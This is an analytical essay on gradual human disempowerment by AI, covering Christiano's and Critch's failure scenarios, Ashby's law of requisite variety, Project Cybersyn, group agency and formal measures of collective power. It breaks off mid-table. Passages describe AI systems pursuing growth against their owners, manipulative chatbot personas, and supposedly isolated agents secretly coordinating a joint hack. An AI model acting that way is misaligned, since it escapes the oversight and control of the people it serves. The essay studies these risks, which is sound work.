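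The argument about culture begins by comparing it with biological evolution. Recipes, songs and ideologies have so far spread only through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such an ideology going. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in other companies' models. Because people did most of the spreading, this case shows only that a cultural pattern can persist in machines as well as in people.

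People could also lose influence over work they still take part in. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies *situational disempowerment*, in which using a chatbot leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not authentically their own. Teams of people and AI systems might have this problem and still outcompete purely human teams. Important work could then drift away from human values.

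Governments have needed their citizens' taxes, military service and everyday obedience. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, which even a dictator has to consider. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated weapons and surveillance would have less to fear from its citizens. The closest existing comparison is the *rentier state*, which relies on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people.

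The evidence from oil is mixed. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that oil wealth did not generally make governments more authoritarian. Established institutions can therefore survive when a government needs its taxpayers less. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and police, while the argument concerns a state that would not need its citizens for this work.

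### When one system is supposed to rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and culture can work against people as easily as for them, so people may not be able to rely on the state to correct the economy, or on culture to correct the state. For decades, for example, tobacco companies used their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes.

Fixing the problem in one system can also create a weakness in another, though the new weakness may be smaller than the original problem. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens who have lost their wages can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the country responds by giving voters more direct power, its government becomes more vulnerable to changes in culture.

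Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live well while their share of influence shrinks. Many Indigenous peoples in North America, for example, now produce more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely than before, yet they have little influence in the states where they live. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even their basic needs.

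When people and AI-run companies want the same scarce things, a fall in people's share of spending can also reduce how much of those things they can buy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to spend 70 of them. Later it produces 10,000 units, and people decide how to spend 1 per cent, or 100 units. They have more to spend than before. But if the price of a plot of farmland has risen in line with total production, from 1 unit to 100, a year's spending buys only one plot, down from 70. People could have plenty of films and medicines and still struggle to afford food.

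### Two earlier scenarios

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at improving whatever its users can measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than actual ones, so a system trained to reduce reported crime might discourage people from reporting it. If companies and governments relied on many such systems, the figures could keep improving while people gradually lost the ability to work out what was going wrong. Christiano called this a "slow-rolling catastrophe". It does not require AI systems that seek power, unlike the essay's other scenario, in which training also produces systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

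Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, focused on the process instead of the systems in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). He described *robust agent-agnostic processes*, which continue even if some participants drop out and produce much the same result whichever agents carry them out. The eviction in Steinbeck's novel would qualify, since another driver would have taken the tractor if the first had refused.

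Critch's main example begins with software that advises managers. Managers find that it can run their staff directly, and the companies that let it do so make decisions faster. These companies prefer to trade with one another because human negotiators slow them down. Eventually, automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing supply one another with everything they need. Their boards no longer understand the business, and governments can't agree on when to slow the companies down. The companies keep expanding until they have used up or polluted things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

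The example leaves open who receives the profits. If the software worked faithfully for a company's shareholders, it would pay them dividends, which they could spend on food, holidays and clean water. Christiano raised this kind of objection in the discussion after Critch's essay. For the companies to trade only with one another, either their software must pursue growth whether or not the owners want it, or the owners must be afraid to take money out while rivals reinvest. The first case would be a failure to make AI do what its owners want. The second would be an arms race like the one between the two lords, and it could happen even if every system obeyed its owner.

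In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch later estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control and die out as a result. This is a personal judgement, and it is better evidence of how seriously he takes the scenario than of how likely it is.

### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios leave out most of what sociologists know about conflict. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. He expects workers who lose their jobs to organise against AI, and people whose livelihoods depend on it to organise in its defence. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

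His historical examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830. The Luddites lost, after Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime and the government sent in thousands of soldiers. The labourers did better, and Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. These cases are good evidence that people resist, but mixed evidence on whether resistance works.

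The disagreement is over whether people's ability to regain influence shrinks as they lose it, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose people start with 100 units of influence and institutions remove 10 per cent of what remains each year. If nothing restores it, people have about half a unit after fifty years. If protests and new laws restore 2 units every year, their influence levels off at 20 units, where the yearly gain equals the yearly loss. But if strikes and votes work less well as institutions need people less, people might restore only 2 per cent of their remaining influence each year. Their influence then falls by 8 per cent a year, leaving about one and a half units after fifty years.

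Jedlička is right that a scenario without resistance is incomplete, but resistance stops the decline only if it doesn't weaken too. Kulveit and colleagues did briefly consider opposition. They expect AI to help governments predict and suppress protests, and companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics, but they don't estimate how strong these effects would be.

Timing therefore matters a lot, because people have the most leverage early on. Hollywood's screenwriters, for example, won limits on the use of AI after a long strike in 2023, when studios still needed them. But if wages are rising during that early period, people may see little reason to use their leverage. Jedlička also allows that some paths could end in disempowerment, and that decades of gradual decline might precede a sudden revolt.

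A decline in human power is not necessarily permanent. Delegating decisions does not by itself meet the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, because people may keep the right to take those decisions back, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

### Ownership, law and better advice

Even if nobody needed their labour, people could live on the profits of AI companies as long as they owned shares and courts upheld their rights. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people comfortable for a time. For the longer term, they cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes fast. For example, English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

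The comparison supports both sides, because the landowners' decline took generations and many of them stayed rich. Ownership would also protect people very unequally. The richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households own, so most people would depend on tax-funded welfare payments. If a few shareholders kept control of the AI companies, the result would be concentrated human power, which investigators could trace to particular people.

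Legal rights protect people only if someone enforces them. Kulveit and colleagues note that people write, interpret and enforce today's laws, and that governments have often seized property and revoked rights. If AI systems drafted laws too complicated for people to follow, citizens might keep their rights on paper but need another AI system to use them. But ordinary people already depend on lawyers to understand the law. Whether they can use their rights depends on finding an adviser who works for them and a court that will listen.

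This suggests a more hopeful reply, which Christiano and others have made. If everyone had an AI adviser that served their interests, the advisers could warn people where events were heading and help them agree on a response. Kulveit and colleagues recommend similar measures, including AI delegates that speak for people and tools for forecasting and bargaining. But they deny that making each system loyal is enough. A loyal adviser to either lord in the arms race would have told him to buy guns, because being the only lord without them was worse.

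A loyal adviser would help more if it could also work out a treaty and check that the other lord was keeping it. So the hopeful reply depends on whether AI makes agreements easier to enforce before it makes competition harder to escape, and neither side has shown which will happen first.

### What people would lose, and who would gain it

The word "disempowerment" covers several different losses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that, even for military AI alone, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines the gradual kind. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three forms:

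- *Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Bales concentrates on cases where they actively use it.
- *Incapacitation* means that people lose the power to build a good life, for example by finding food, shelter and friends.
- *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

Domination requires someone or something that dominates, but the other two forms don't. Bales points out that power over others always comes at someone's expense, whereas one party can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and makes other people more capable too. So the claim that AI systems will become powerful doesn't by itself show that people will become powerless.

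Relative disempowerment resembles disenfranchisement without incapacitation. For example, Bales imagines people running a flourishing Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. Absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation, and neither has to involve domination. Bales focuses mainly on AI systems that seize power and sets the dispersed case aside as too complex for his paper. But he accepts that many systems with modest goals could together leave people without the resources they need, as a swarm of locusts can strip a field.

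Many AI systems might also act together on purpose. Suppose a company tests the hacking abilities of several hundred AI agents that are meant to be isolated, and the agents find a way to exchange messages and break into another firm's computers together. Tests of each agent alone would have underestimated what they could do as a group. But this would not be institutional drift, because employers, courts and governments would still need people as much as before. The agents would also be pursuing a task, the attack might be over in days, and the company could identify the agents and shut them down.

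Chin and colleagues' account of loss of control doesn't depend on finding such a group. They define control as setting plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieving them. This excludes results that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and results that depend on luck, such as winning a lottery. People must also be able to change their goals, notice what is happening, decide what to do and act on the decision. Humanity had some control over the ozone layer by this definition, because scientists found that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer has slowly begun to recover.

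People can lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it. If lawyers and litigants flood a court with fake evidence made by AI, the judges become less able to reach sound verdicts, but no AI system gains influence over the verdicts. Chin and colleagues expect humanity to lose control mostly through an accumulation of local decisions to delegate, many of them reasonable. They also acknowledge that humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed way of steering itself, which makes it harder to say when humanity has failed to achieve a goal.

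A further difficulty with their definition is that what counts as plausible depends on who sets the goal and on the circumstances. Suppose that voters gradually stop hoping to change government policy and want only to choose their own entertainment. They might achieve every goal they still have and appear to be fully in control. Chin and colleagues can reply that these voters have lost the ability to set larger goals. To show this, a researcher would have to know which goals the voters could once have pursued. The same applies to the Skolt family whose grandchildren no longer think of keeping reindeer.

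## Requisite variety and the limits of regulators

Even people whose aims never change can lose control if trouble starts to come in more forms than they can respond to. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of *cybernetics* (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), worked out a limit on what anyone in this position can achieve. He published it in 1956 and returned to it in a 1958 paper, *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, reprinted in a 1991 collection.

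Ashby called anything that tries to keep an outcome within acceptable bounds a *regulator*, and anything that tends to push the outcome out of bounds a *disturbance*. *Variety* is the number of distinct possibilities. His law of *requisite variety* is that a regulator needs enough distinct responses to match the distinct disturbances it faces.

### A ferry and its jetty

Suppose a ferry crosses a river whose current carries it between 0 and 50 metres downstream, depending on the day. The pilot can see how strong the current is before she sets off. She can aim at the jetty, or 10 or 20 metres upstream of it. The table shows where she lands in metres downstream of the jetty, with negative numbers for places upstream.

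| Current carries the ferry | Aim straight | Aim 10 m upstream | Aim 20 m upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| 10 m | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 20 m | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 m | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 m | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 50 m | 50 | 40 | 30 |

No landing place appears twice in the same column. Ashby's law depends on this condition, which means that one response cannot turn different disturbances into the same outcome. Each landing place therefore appears at most three times in the table, once for each aim, so the pilot can land in the same place in at most three of the six currents. She needs at least 6 ÷ 3 = 2 landing places. She can keep to two by landing at the jetty in the three weaker currents and 30 metres downstream in the three stronger ones.

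The same reasoning works for any table of this kind. The number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. In bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

outcome variety ≥ disturbance variety − regulator variety

If the river has 64 possible currents (6 bits) and the pilot has 4 aims (2 bits), she is left with at least 16 landing places (6 − 2 = 4 bits). If the river has 1,024 possible currents (10 bits), the same 4 aims leave at least 256 landing places (10 − 2 = 8 bits). She is as skilled as before, but she would now need 64 aims to limit the landing places to 16.

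The law of requisite variety sets only the minimum number of responses a regulator needs. A regulator with many responses can still fail if they are the wrong ones. For example, a pilot who could steer for a hundred different points, all downstream of the jetty, would never reach it.

### When one response is enough

The condition often fails. If the ferry company attaches the ferry to a cable across the river, the ferry reaches the jetty in every current and the pilot doesn't have to respond. Ashby compared passive defences like this to a tortoise's shell, and active regulation to a fencer who has to see and parry each thrust. *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for passive defences by subtracting a further term, K, for *buffering*. If each aim brought eight currents to the same landing place, K would be 3 bits, and the minimum for 64 currents and 4 aims would fall from 16 landing places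 to 2.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook ways of controlling things. He is right that no experiment could refute it, as Ashby also said. But we need evidence to establish whether the condition holds in a particular case. Clean water protects a town against cholera and typhoid whether or not anyone can tell the two apart. A health minister who thought the law required a separate response to each disease might fail to build the waterworks that would protect against both.

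### What a regulator has to know

The pilot can do little to achieve her four aims if she can't see the current. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that regulators need more than information about the present disturbance. The title became a slogan, but the theorem is narrower than the title suggests.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes. Suppose that in one current the pilot sometimes lands at the jetty and sometimes on a mudbank. She could make her landings more predictable by always choosing whichever of the two is more common across all her crossings. An optimal pilot therefore gets the same outcome every time she meets the same current. If several aims would produce that outcome, she needs only one of them. So the simplest optimal regulator follows a rule that assigns one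 action to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

By this standard, a pilot who hits the same rock every day is an optimal regulator, because her outcomes are perfectly predictable. A rule that assigns the same action to every state also counts as a model, so the pilot of the cable ferry counts as modelling the river even though she does nothing. Conant and Ashby add that a regulator can be equally successful without being a model if it is more complicated than necessary. Chin and colleagues cite the theorem to support the claim that decision-makers need a good model of their environment. The theorem doesn't establish this in the ordinary sense of "model", though the claim is plausible.

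John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proved a stronger version of the theorem in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His regulator has to store its observations before it learns which of many tasks it will face. If there are enough possible tasks, it can do its best at all of them only by keeping everything its observations reveal about the state of the system. This stored information is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model. The result also suggests why an office can rely on a rulebook if it has one routine task, but not if it has to deal with surprises.

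Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd measured how much a regulator can gain from information in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). In *open-loop* control the controller acts without looking at the system, and in *closed-loop* control it looks first. If ΔH is the amount by which control reduces uncertainty about the result, then

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

where I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller. In other words, as they explain in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, one bit of information can improve control by at most one bit.

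Suppose the pilot has 64 aims, enough to reach the jetty in any of 64 equally likely currents, but her gauge shows only which of four equal bands the current is in. Without the gauge, no aim would make her landing place less uncertain, so ΔH(open) is 0. The gauge provides 2 bits, which can reduce this uncertainty from 6 bits to 4 at best, equivalent to 16 equally likely landing places. A more precise rudder would not help her, and she does no better than a pilot who can see the current perfectly but has only four aims.

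*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the bound for a single act of control. A pilot who checks her position midstream and corrects her course gets more information, and may do better. The bound also does not account for how much each error matters, although *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general costs.

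The timing of information also matters. Conant and Ashby point out that a cow's nervous system senses cold air at the skin and generates heat before the blood cools. A regulator that waited for the blood to cool could never keep the blood's temperature perfectly steady. Similarly, a safety inspector who hears about a dangerous machine only after it has injured someone is too late to prevent that injury.

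### Steady outcomes and a choice of outcomes

Requisite variety and empowerment both depend on how many distinguishable effects an agent's actions can have. If the pilot has four aims and can see the current, she can choose among four landing places on any given day, so her empowerment is 2 bits. Ashby's law subtracts the same 2 bits from the variety of the currents.

But Ashby's law concerns how well a regulator keeps outcomes within bounds, whereas empowerment measures the range of outcomes an agent can produce. The cable makes the ferry land at the jetty every time and reduces the pilot's empowerment to 0. The passengers lose nothing as long as somebody can still decide where to put the cable, since control in Chin and colleagues' sense includes setting the goal as well as achieving it.

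Empowerment can also fail to reflect a loss that Ashby's law captures. When the number of possible currents rises from 64 to 1,024, the pilot can still choose among four landing places each day, so her empowerment stays at 2 bits. But if she always wants to reach the jetty, and all the currents are equally likely, her best possible chance of reaching it falls from 1 in 16 to 1 in 256. Goal-attainment power would reflect this drop, provided the modeller had listed reaching the jetty as a goal.

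### Managers, telex machines and squirrels

Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a British management consultant, applied Ashby's law to organisations in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and later books. No manager can respond separately to everything that thousands of customers and employees do, so Beer advised managers to *attenuate*, or reduce, the variety that reaches them and *amplify* their own responses. A weekly report limited to unusual figures attenuates variety. A price list that five hundred branches follow amplifies a manager's responses, as does allowing each branch to settle its own complaints.

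A drawback of attenuation is that managers can't respond to differences that their reports leave out. If a benefits form has no space for a claimant to explain that her wages vary from week to week, the official who reads it will treat her like someone with a steady income.

Beer had a chance to try his ideas on a national economy in 1971, when Salvador Allende's government in Chile hired him to help coordinate its newly nationalised industries. *Project Cybersyn* linked factories to Santiago by telex, a network of machines that sent typed messages over long distances. Software compared each factory's figures with its past performance and flagged unusual changes. The factory's managers had a limited time to fix a problem before the warning went to the next level, so most disturbances were supposed to be handled by the people who understood them.

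In October 1972, a strike by truck owners threatened the supply of food and fuel. Officials used the telex network to find out where goods were short and which roads were open, and to direct the trucks that were still running. According to Eden Medina's history of the project, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), the network helped the government survive the strike. But Allende also had to bring military officers into his cabinet to end the strike, and a coup ended the project in September 1973. The strike is reasonable evidence that fast local reports help a government respond to a crisis, but hardly any evidence for the rest of Beer's design, which was never fully in operation.

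In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies uses Beer's ideas to explain why it can be impossible to find anyone who will take responsibility for a decision. In 1999, 440 squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport without the right papers, and the airline's staff killed them in an industrial shredder. The staff were following instructions that didn't allow a more sensible response. Davies calls this kind of arrangement an *accountability sink*. The people affected can complain only to someone who has no power to change the decision, and their complaints never reach anyone who does.

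Rulebooks often exist for good reasons, such as preventing officials from favouring their friends. But managers learn that a rule is failing partly from complaints, and by Touchette and Lloyd's bound, managers who lose that information have less scope to correct the rule. The power in the squirrel case was hidden rather than dispersed, because a persistent investigator could have found out who wrote the instructions and who accepted them. It would have been closer to dispersed power if whoever wrote the instructions had retired and nobody left in either organisation knew how to change the rule safely.

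### AI on both sides of the inequality

AI can affect both the variety of a regulator's responses and the variety of the disturbances the regulator faces. Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic variety*, what a system can do, from *effective variety*, what it will do in operation. If a boiler's owner sets it never to run at full power, its effective variety is lower than its intrinsic variety, and it may fail in a blizzard that it could have handled at full power.

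Chin and colleagues' example for groups is Klarna, a payments company that introduced an AI assistant for customer service. The company reported that in its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, did the work of 700 people and settled routine queries in under two minutes instead of eleven. Klarna reduced its workforce. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the cuts had gone too far and started hiring again. Chin and colleagues interpret this as a loss of requisite variety that did not show in the average figures. Their interpretation fits the reports, though other cost-cutting might also have played a part. Klarna noticed the problem and could still find people to hire, so it had not permanently lost control of its service. Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps.

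AI can also overload an institution whose capacity has not fallen. An online archive of computer science papers, for example, received so many low-quality submissions that it began to require review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first. In Beer's terms, this rule attenuated the incoming variety, but it also excluded good reviews that no journal had yet accepted.

Chin and colleagues worry that humanity as a whole will come to rely on a few similar AI models for many decisions. They cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market for business access to large language models. If three lenders each wrongly reject one applicant in ten and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly reject one applicant in a thousand. If they use the same model and make the same errors, all three will wrongly reject one in ten. Three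 independent lenders can also give an applicant eight combinations of answers, or 3 bits of variety, while three lenders who always agree can give only two, or 1 bit.

Market share doesn't measure how similar lenders' errors are, because lenders could set up the same model differently or send doubtful cases to people. Chin and colleagues suggest copying the rules for very large banks, which must hold more capital as they become more important to the financial system. Regulators keep the strictest category empty to deter any bank from growing into it.

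### How far the law applies to institutions

Anyone who applies Ashby's law to a government has to decide what counts as a distinct disturbance. A tax office could sort the returns it receives into 64 types or 1,024, and by the second count it would seem to need sixteen times as many responses, although nobody's tax affairs had changed. The number of distinct outcomes also depends on the description. For passengers who care only about getting ashore dry, all 256 landing places may count as a single outcome. So a large number of disturbances doesn't by itself show that an institution is failing. It is more informative to keep the description fixed and check whether disturbances have grown faster than responses.

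Counting only a government's responses also underestimates how much a society can respond to. When frost destroys part of the coffee crop, the price rises, some people drink tea and growers elsewhere plant more bushes, although no office has worked out what each of them should do. Judges working separately resolve disputes that no legislator foresaw. A society can therefore be well regulated even if its ministries are weak. But a market can balance supply and demand without anybody having chosen the result, and the price may be more than poor families can pay. If nobody can change that result, the society is well regulated but people have little control over it.

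Ashby concluded from his law of requisite variety that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to that of one man. Regulating a country, in this sense, is different from choosing its goals. Hitler could start a war with a short order, but he couldn't personally correct every departure from his orders. He needed officials to do that, and his control depended on whether they pursued the goals he had set.

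Government agencies that use AI will depend on it in a similar way. Suppose 100 tax inspectors can each check 1,000 returns a year, and AI helps people file a million complicated returns. The inspectors can check only 10 per cent of them. If AI also lets each inspector check 10,000, they can check every return. The law of requisite variety therefore doesn't imply that regulators must fall behind, because they can use the same technology as the people they regulate.

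An inspector who supervises 10,000 automated checks cannot review each one, but she can review a random sample. If 2 per cent of the checks are faulty, a sample of 200 has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and she can then have the software corrected instead of correcting each return. If one check in 10,000 is faulty, the same sample has about a 2 per cent chance of including it. Sampling can therefore give her good control over common errors but almost none over rare ones, some of which may be disastrous.

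If the AI system works well, the office may also be tempted to cut its staff. If it keeps 20 inspectors and the system then fails, or its supplier withdraws it, they can check only 2 per cent of the returns. They may also be out of practice. Chin and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who had regularly used AI during bowel examinations became worse at finding precancerous growths without it. The study compared examinations without AI before and after the clinics introduced it, so other changes at the clinics might explain part of the decline. An office could reduce this risk by having some inspectors check returns without AI each month, but it would have to pay for work that seems unnecessary while the system works well.

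## Humanity as a group agent whose power can be measured

To calculate humanity's empowerment, a researcher has to treat about eight billion people as one agent, though they may not be one. If a tax office has too few inspectors, its director can hire more. Nobody has similar authority over humanity, so it is less clear who would notice that humanity was losing control or decide how to respond.

### When a group is an agent

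In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit describe an agent as something that has a picture of how things are and aims for how they should be, and that acts when the two differ. Their simplest example is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. A group is an agent if its members are organised so that the group itself forms judgements and aims and acts on them. A company with a working board usually meets this condition, unlike a crowd leaving a stadium.

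A group agent's judgements must also be reasonably consistent, because a group that accepts contradictory claims can't act on all of them. Majority voting does not guarantee consistency. Suppose three judges must decide whether a timber merchant owes damages. By law, she owes damages only if she had a valid contract and broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did she break its terms? | Does she owe damages? |
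|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. If each judge were equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on the first two questions, this would happen in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 per cent. The figure rises towards 25 per cent as judges are added.

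List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Any voting rule will sometimes produce contradictory answers if it allows members to hold any consistent views, gives every member equal weight, produces an answer to every question, and settles each question in the same way, using only members' answers to that question.

The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the contract and the breach, then working out what follows. The merchant then has to pay, although two of the three judges think she owes nothing. If the law had three requirements, each judge might think a different one had not been met. Each requirement would still have a majority, so the court would order a payment that all three judges thought wrong. Steinbeck's bank, whose men may all hate what it does, could reach decisions this way without being a monster. List and Pettit conclude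 that we can't always work out a group's judgement on a question from its members' judgements on it. This is one of their main reasons for counting some groups as agents in their own right.

The procedure gives members a reason to vote dishonestly. For example, Judge B could save the merchant by denying that there was a contract.

### Whether humanity qualifies

Chin and colleagues write that humanity has "no defined locus of authority" but sometimes behaves like a single entity. They suggest that the United Nations acted on humanity's behalf when it set development goals for the world, and that its slowness may be an advantage because it leaves time to check whether a new goal benefits people.

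The protection of the ozone layer is probably the best example of humanity acting as a group agent. After governments banned the chemicals that were damaging it, manufacturers turned to substitutes that proved to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too. They changed their policy when its effects turned out to be different from what they had expected, which is roughly the test of agency that Kenton and colleagues propose.

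Climate policy as a whole is a worse fit. In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to keep global warming well below 2 degrees, but the emissions cuts they had pledged were too small to achieve this. Each government had set its own pledge, and nobody had the authority to make the pledges meet the common goal.

Humanity therefore seems to meet List and Pettit's conditions on a few subjects, and only through bodies in which governments rather than people vote. Chin and colleagues define an entity as something that can set goals, and they count humanity as one. But they write that humanity's goals "are not set but emerge" from the interactions of billions of people. If so, humanity usually lacks the ability that their definition requires.

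Philosophers who write about global poverty and climate change disagree over whether a group must be an agent to have duties. Bill Wringe argues in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010) that the world's population can have a duty as a whole without being an agent, because the individuals in it are the ones who have to act. Virginia Held had made a related argument in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). In her example, strangers in a subway car watch one passenger strangle another when together they could easily stop him. They may share responsibility for doing nothing or, if it isn't obvious what to do, for failing to organise themselves.

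Stephanie Collins denies this in *Group Duties* (2019). In her view, only a group with a procedure for making decisions can have duties, so humanity has none, although individuals may have a duty to help create a group that could act. Collins, Wringe and Held would all tell the passengers to get together and stop the attack. But they give different answers to the question Hayward and Lukes left open, of whether people who could change something together already have the power to do so. Collins's account suggests that unorganised people do not yet have it as a group, whereas Wringe and Held take seriously what such people could do if they organised.

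### Combining individual figures

A researcher can avoid the question of group agency by measuring each person's power separately and then combining the results. Heitzig and Potham do this with their measure of goal-attainment power. If I is a person's power in bits, their aggregate for a whole population is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over everyone and ξ (xi) is a positive number. A larger ξ gives more weight to the people with the least power.

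Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 2 bits each. The sum is ¼ + ¼ = ½, so P is 1 bit. If one of them has 4 bits and the other has none, the sum is 1/16 + 1 and P is about −0.09 bits, although their powers still add up to 4. Heitzig and Potham wanted particularly strong protection for a person's last bit. With ξ = 1, taking someone from 1 bit to 0 lowers P no matter how much power one other person with 1 bit gains, and with ξ = 2 it lowers P no matter how much three such people gain.

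Their long-term version also penalises uncertainty. In its simplest form, for a single future moment, it averages 2^(−P) over the possible futures and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of that average. An even chance of P being 0 or 4 scores 0.91 bits, while a guaranteed P of 2 scores 2 bits.

P is meant to guide an AI system's choice of whom to protect. It is not a total of individuals' power, and it is a poor way to compare populations of different sizes because it falls as people are added. Seven people with 1 bit each have a P of −1.81 bits, and a hundred such people have a P of −5.64 bits. A country would therefore appear to lose power whenever a child was born, even if nobody else's life had changed.

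P also depends only on individuals' separate powers, because Heitzig and Potham adopt this as an axiom. If a population became better at acting together, P would change only if that also changed what particular individuals could achieve. Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of measuring what a group could achieve if it pursued collective goals, but do not adopt it.

### A council of seven

*Joint capacity* is the empowerment of a set of agents treated as a single source of action. It differs from each agent's individual empowerment and from any aggregate of those individual values, as the example of a town council shows.

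Suppose seven councillors vote yes or no on whether to build a bridge, with four yes votes needed to pass the proposal. If six of them vote at random, the seventh councillor's vote changes the result only when they split three to three, which happens in 20 of 64 cases. The bridge goes ahead with probability 42/64 if she votes yes and 22/64 if she votes no. Her empowerment is about 0.072 bits, and the sum for all seven councillors, each calculated this way, is about 0.50 bits.

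The council as a whole can cast 128 patterns of votes, but these lead to only two results, a bridge or no bridge. Its joint capacity is therefore log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

The sum of the individual figures depends on what each councillor expects or knows, while the council's joint capacity stays at 1 bit, so the sum is not an estimate of joint capacity. If each councillor learned the other six votes before choosing, her average empowerment would be 0.31 bits, and the seven figures would add up to 2.19. If all seven always voted yes from habit, no councillor could change the result alone, and the figures would add up to 0.

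The gap between individual and joint capacity is much wider for humanity. If eight billion people voted at random on one yes-or-no question, each person's capacity would be about 0.06 billionths of a bit. These would add up to about 0.46 bits, close to the council's total, and joint capacity would again be 1 bit. An individual figure near zero is therefore normal in any large democracy and does not show that voters as a group are powerless.

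But joint capacity has a serious flaw as a measure of a group's power. Suppose each councillor votes by tossing a coin. The bridge then goes ahead half the time, and the seven votes determine the result. The mutual information between the votes and the result is 1 bit, which is the maximum. So seven people who have never spoken, and who don't care about the bridge, have the same joint capacity as a council that debates the plan and carries out its decision.

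Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, emphasise that empowerment assumes an agent free to choose its actions without constraint. This is often a reasonable simplification for one person, but for a group it assumes that somebody or something can direct all the members at once, which is most of what List and Pettit's conditions require. Heitzig and Potham noted in 2025 that the behaviour achieving the maximum is typically close to random, as in the coin-tossing council.

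A measure based on collective goals would show the difference. If the council's two possible goals are building the bridge and rejecting it, the formula for individual goal-attainment power with ζ = 2 gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit for a council that reliably gets the result it wants. The coin-tossers reach either goal only half the time, so their power is log₂ (¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. If each councillor backed the council's goal nine times in ten, the council would succeed 99.7 per cent of the time and have 0.99 bits, but at six times in ten it would succeed 71 per cent of the time and have 0.01 bits.

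This seems a better measure, but it requires a researcher to say what the members would do if the group had a given goal. A council's recorded votes may show this, but there may be no fact about what eight billion people would do if humanity had a given goal, because humanity has no settled way of forming goals. The calculation assumes that the group is an agent, so it can't show that it is one.

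### Coleman's power to act

The American sociologist James Coleman proposed a different measure in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1971). He counted the possible patterns of votes and asked what share of them would pass a proposal. He also measured how often one member could block a proposal that would otherwise pass, or pass one that would otherwise fail, by changing their vote. The council's figures depend heavily on how many votes it requires:

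| Votes needed | Patterns that pass | Passing patterns one member could block | Failing patterns one member could pass | Joint capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 of 128 | 1 of 127 | 1 of 1 | 1 bit |
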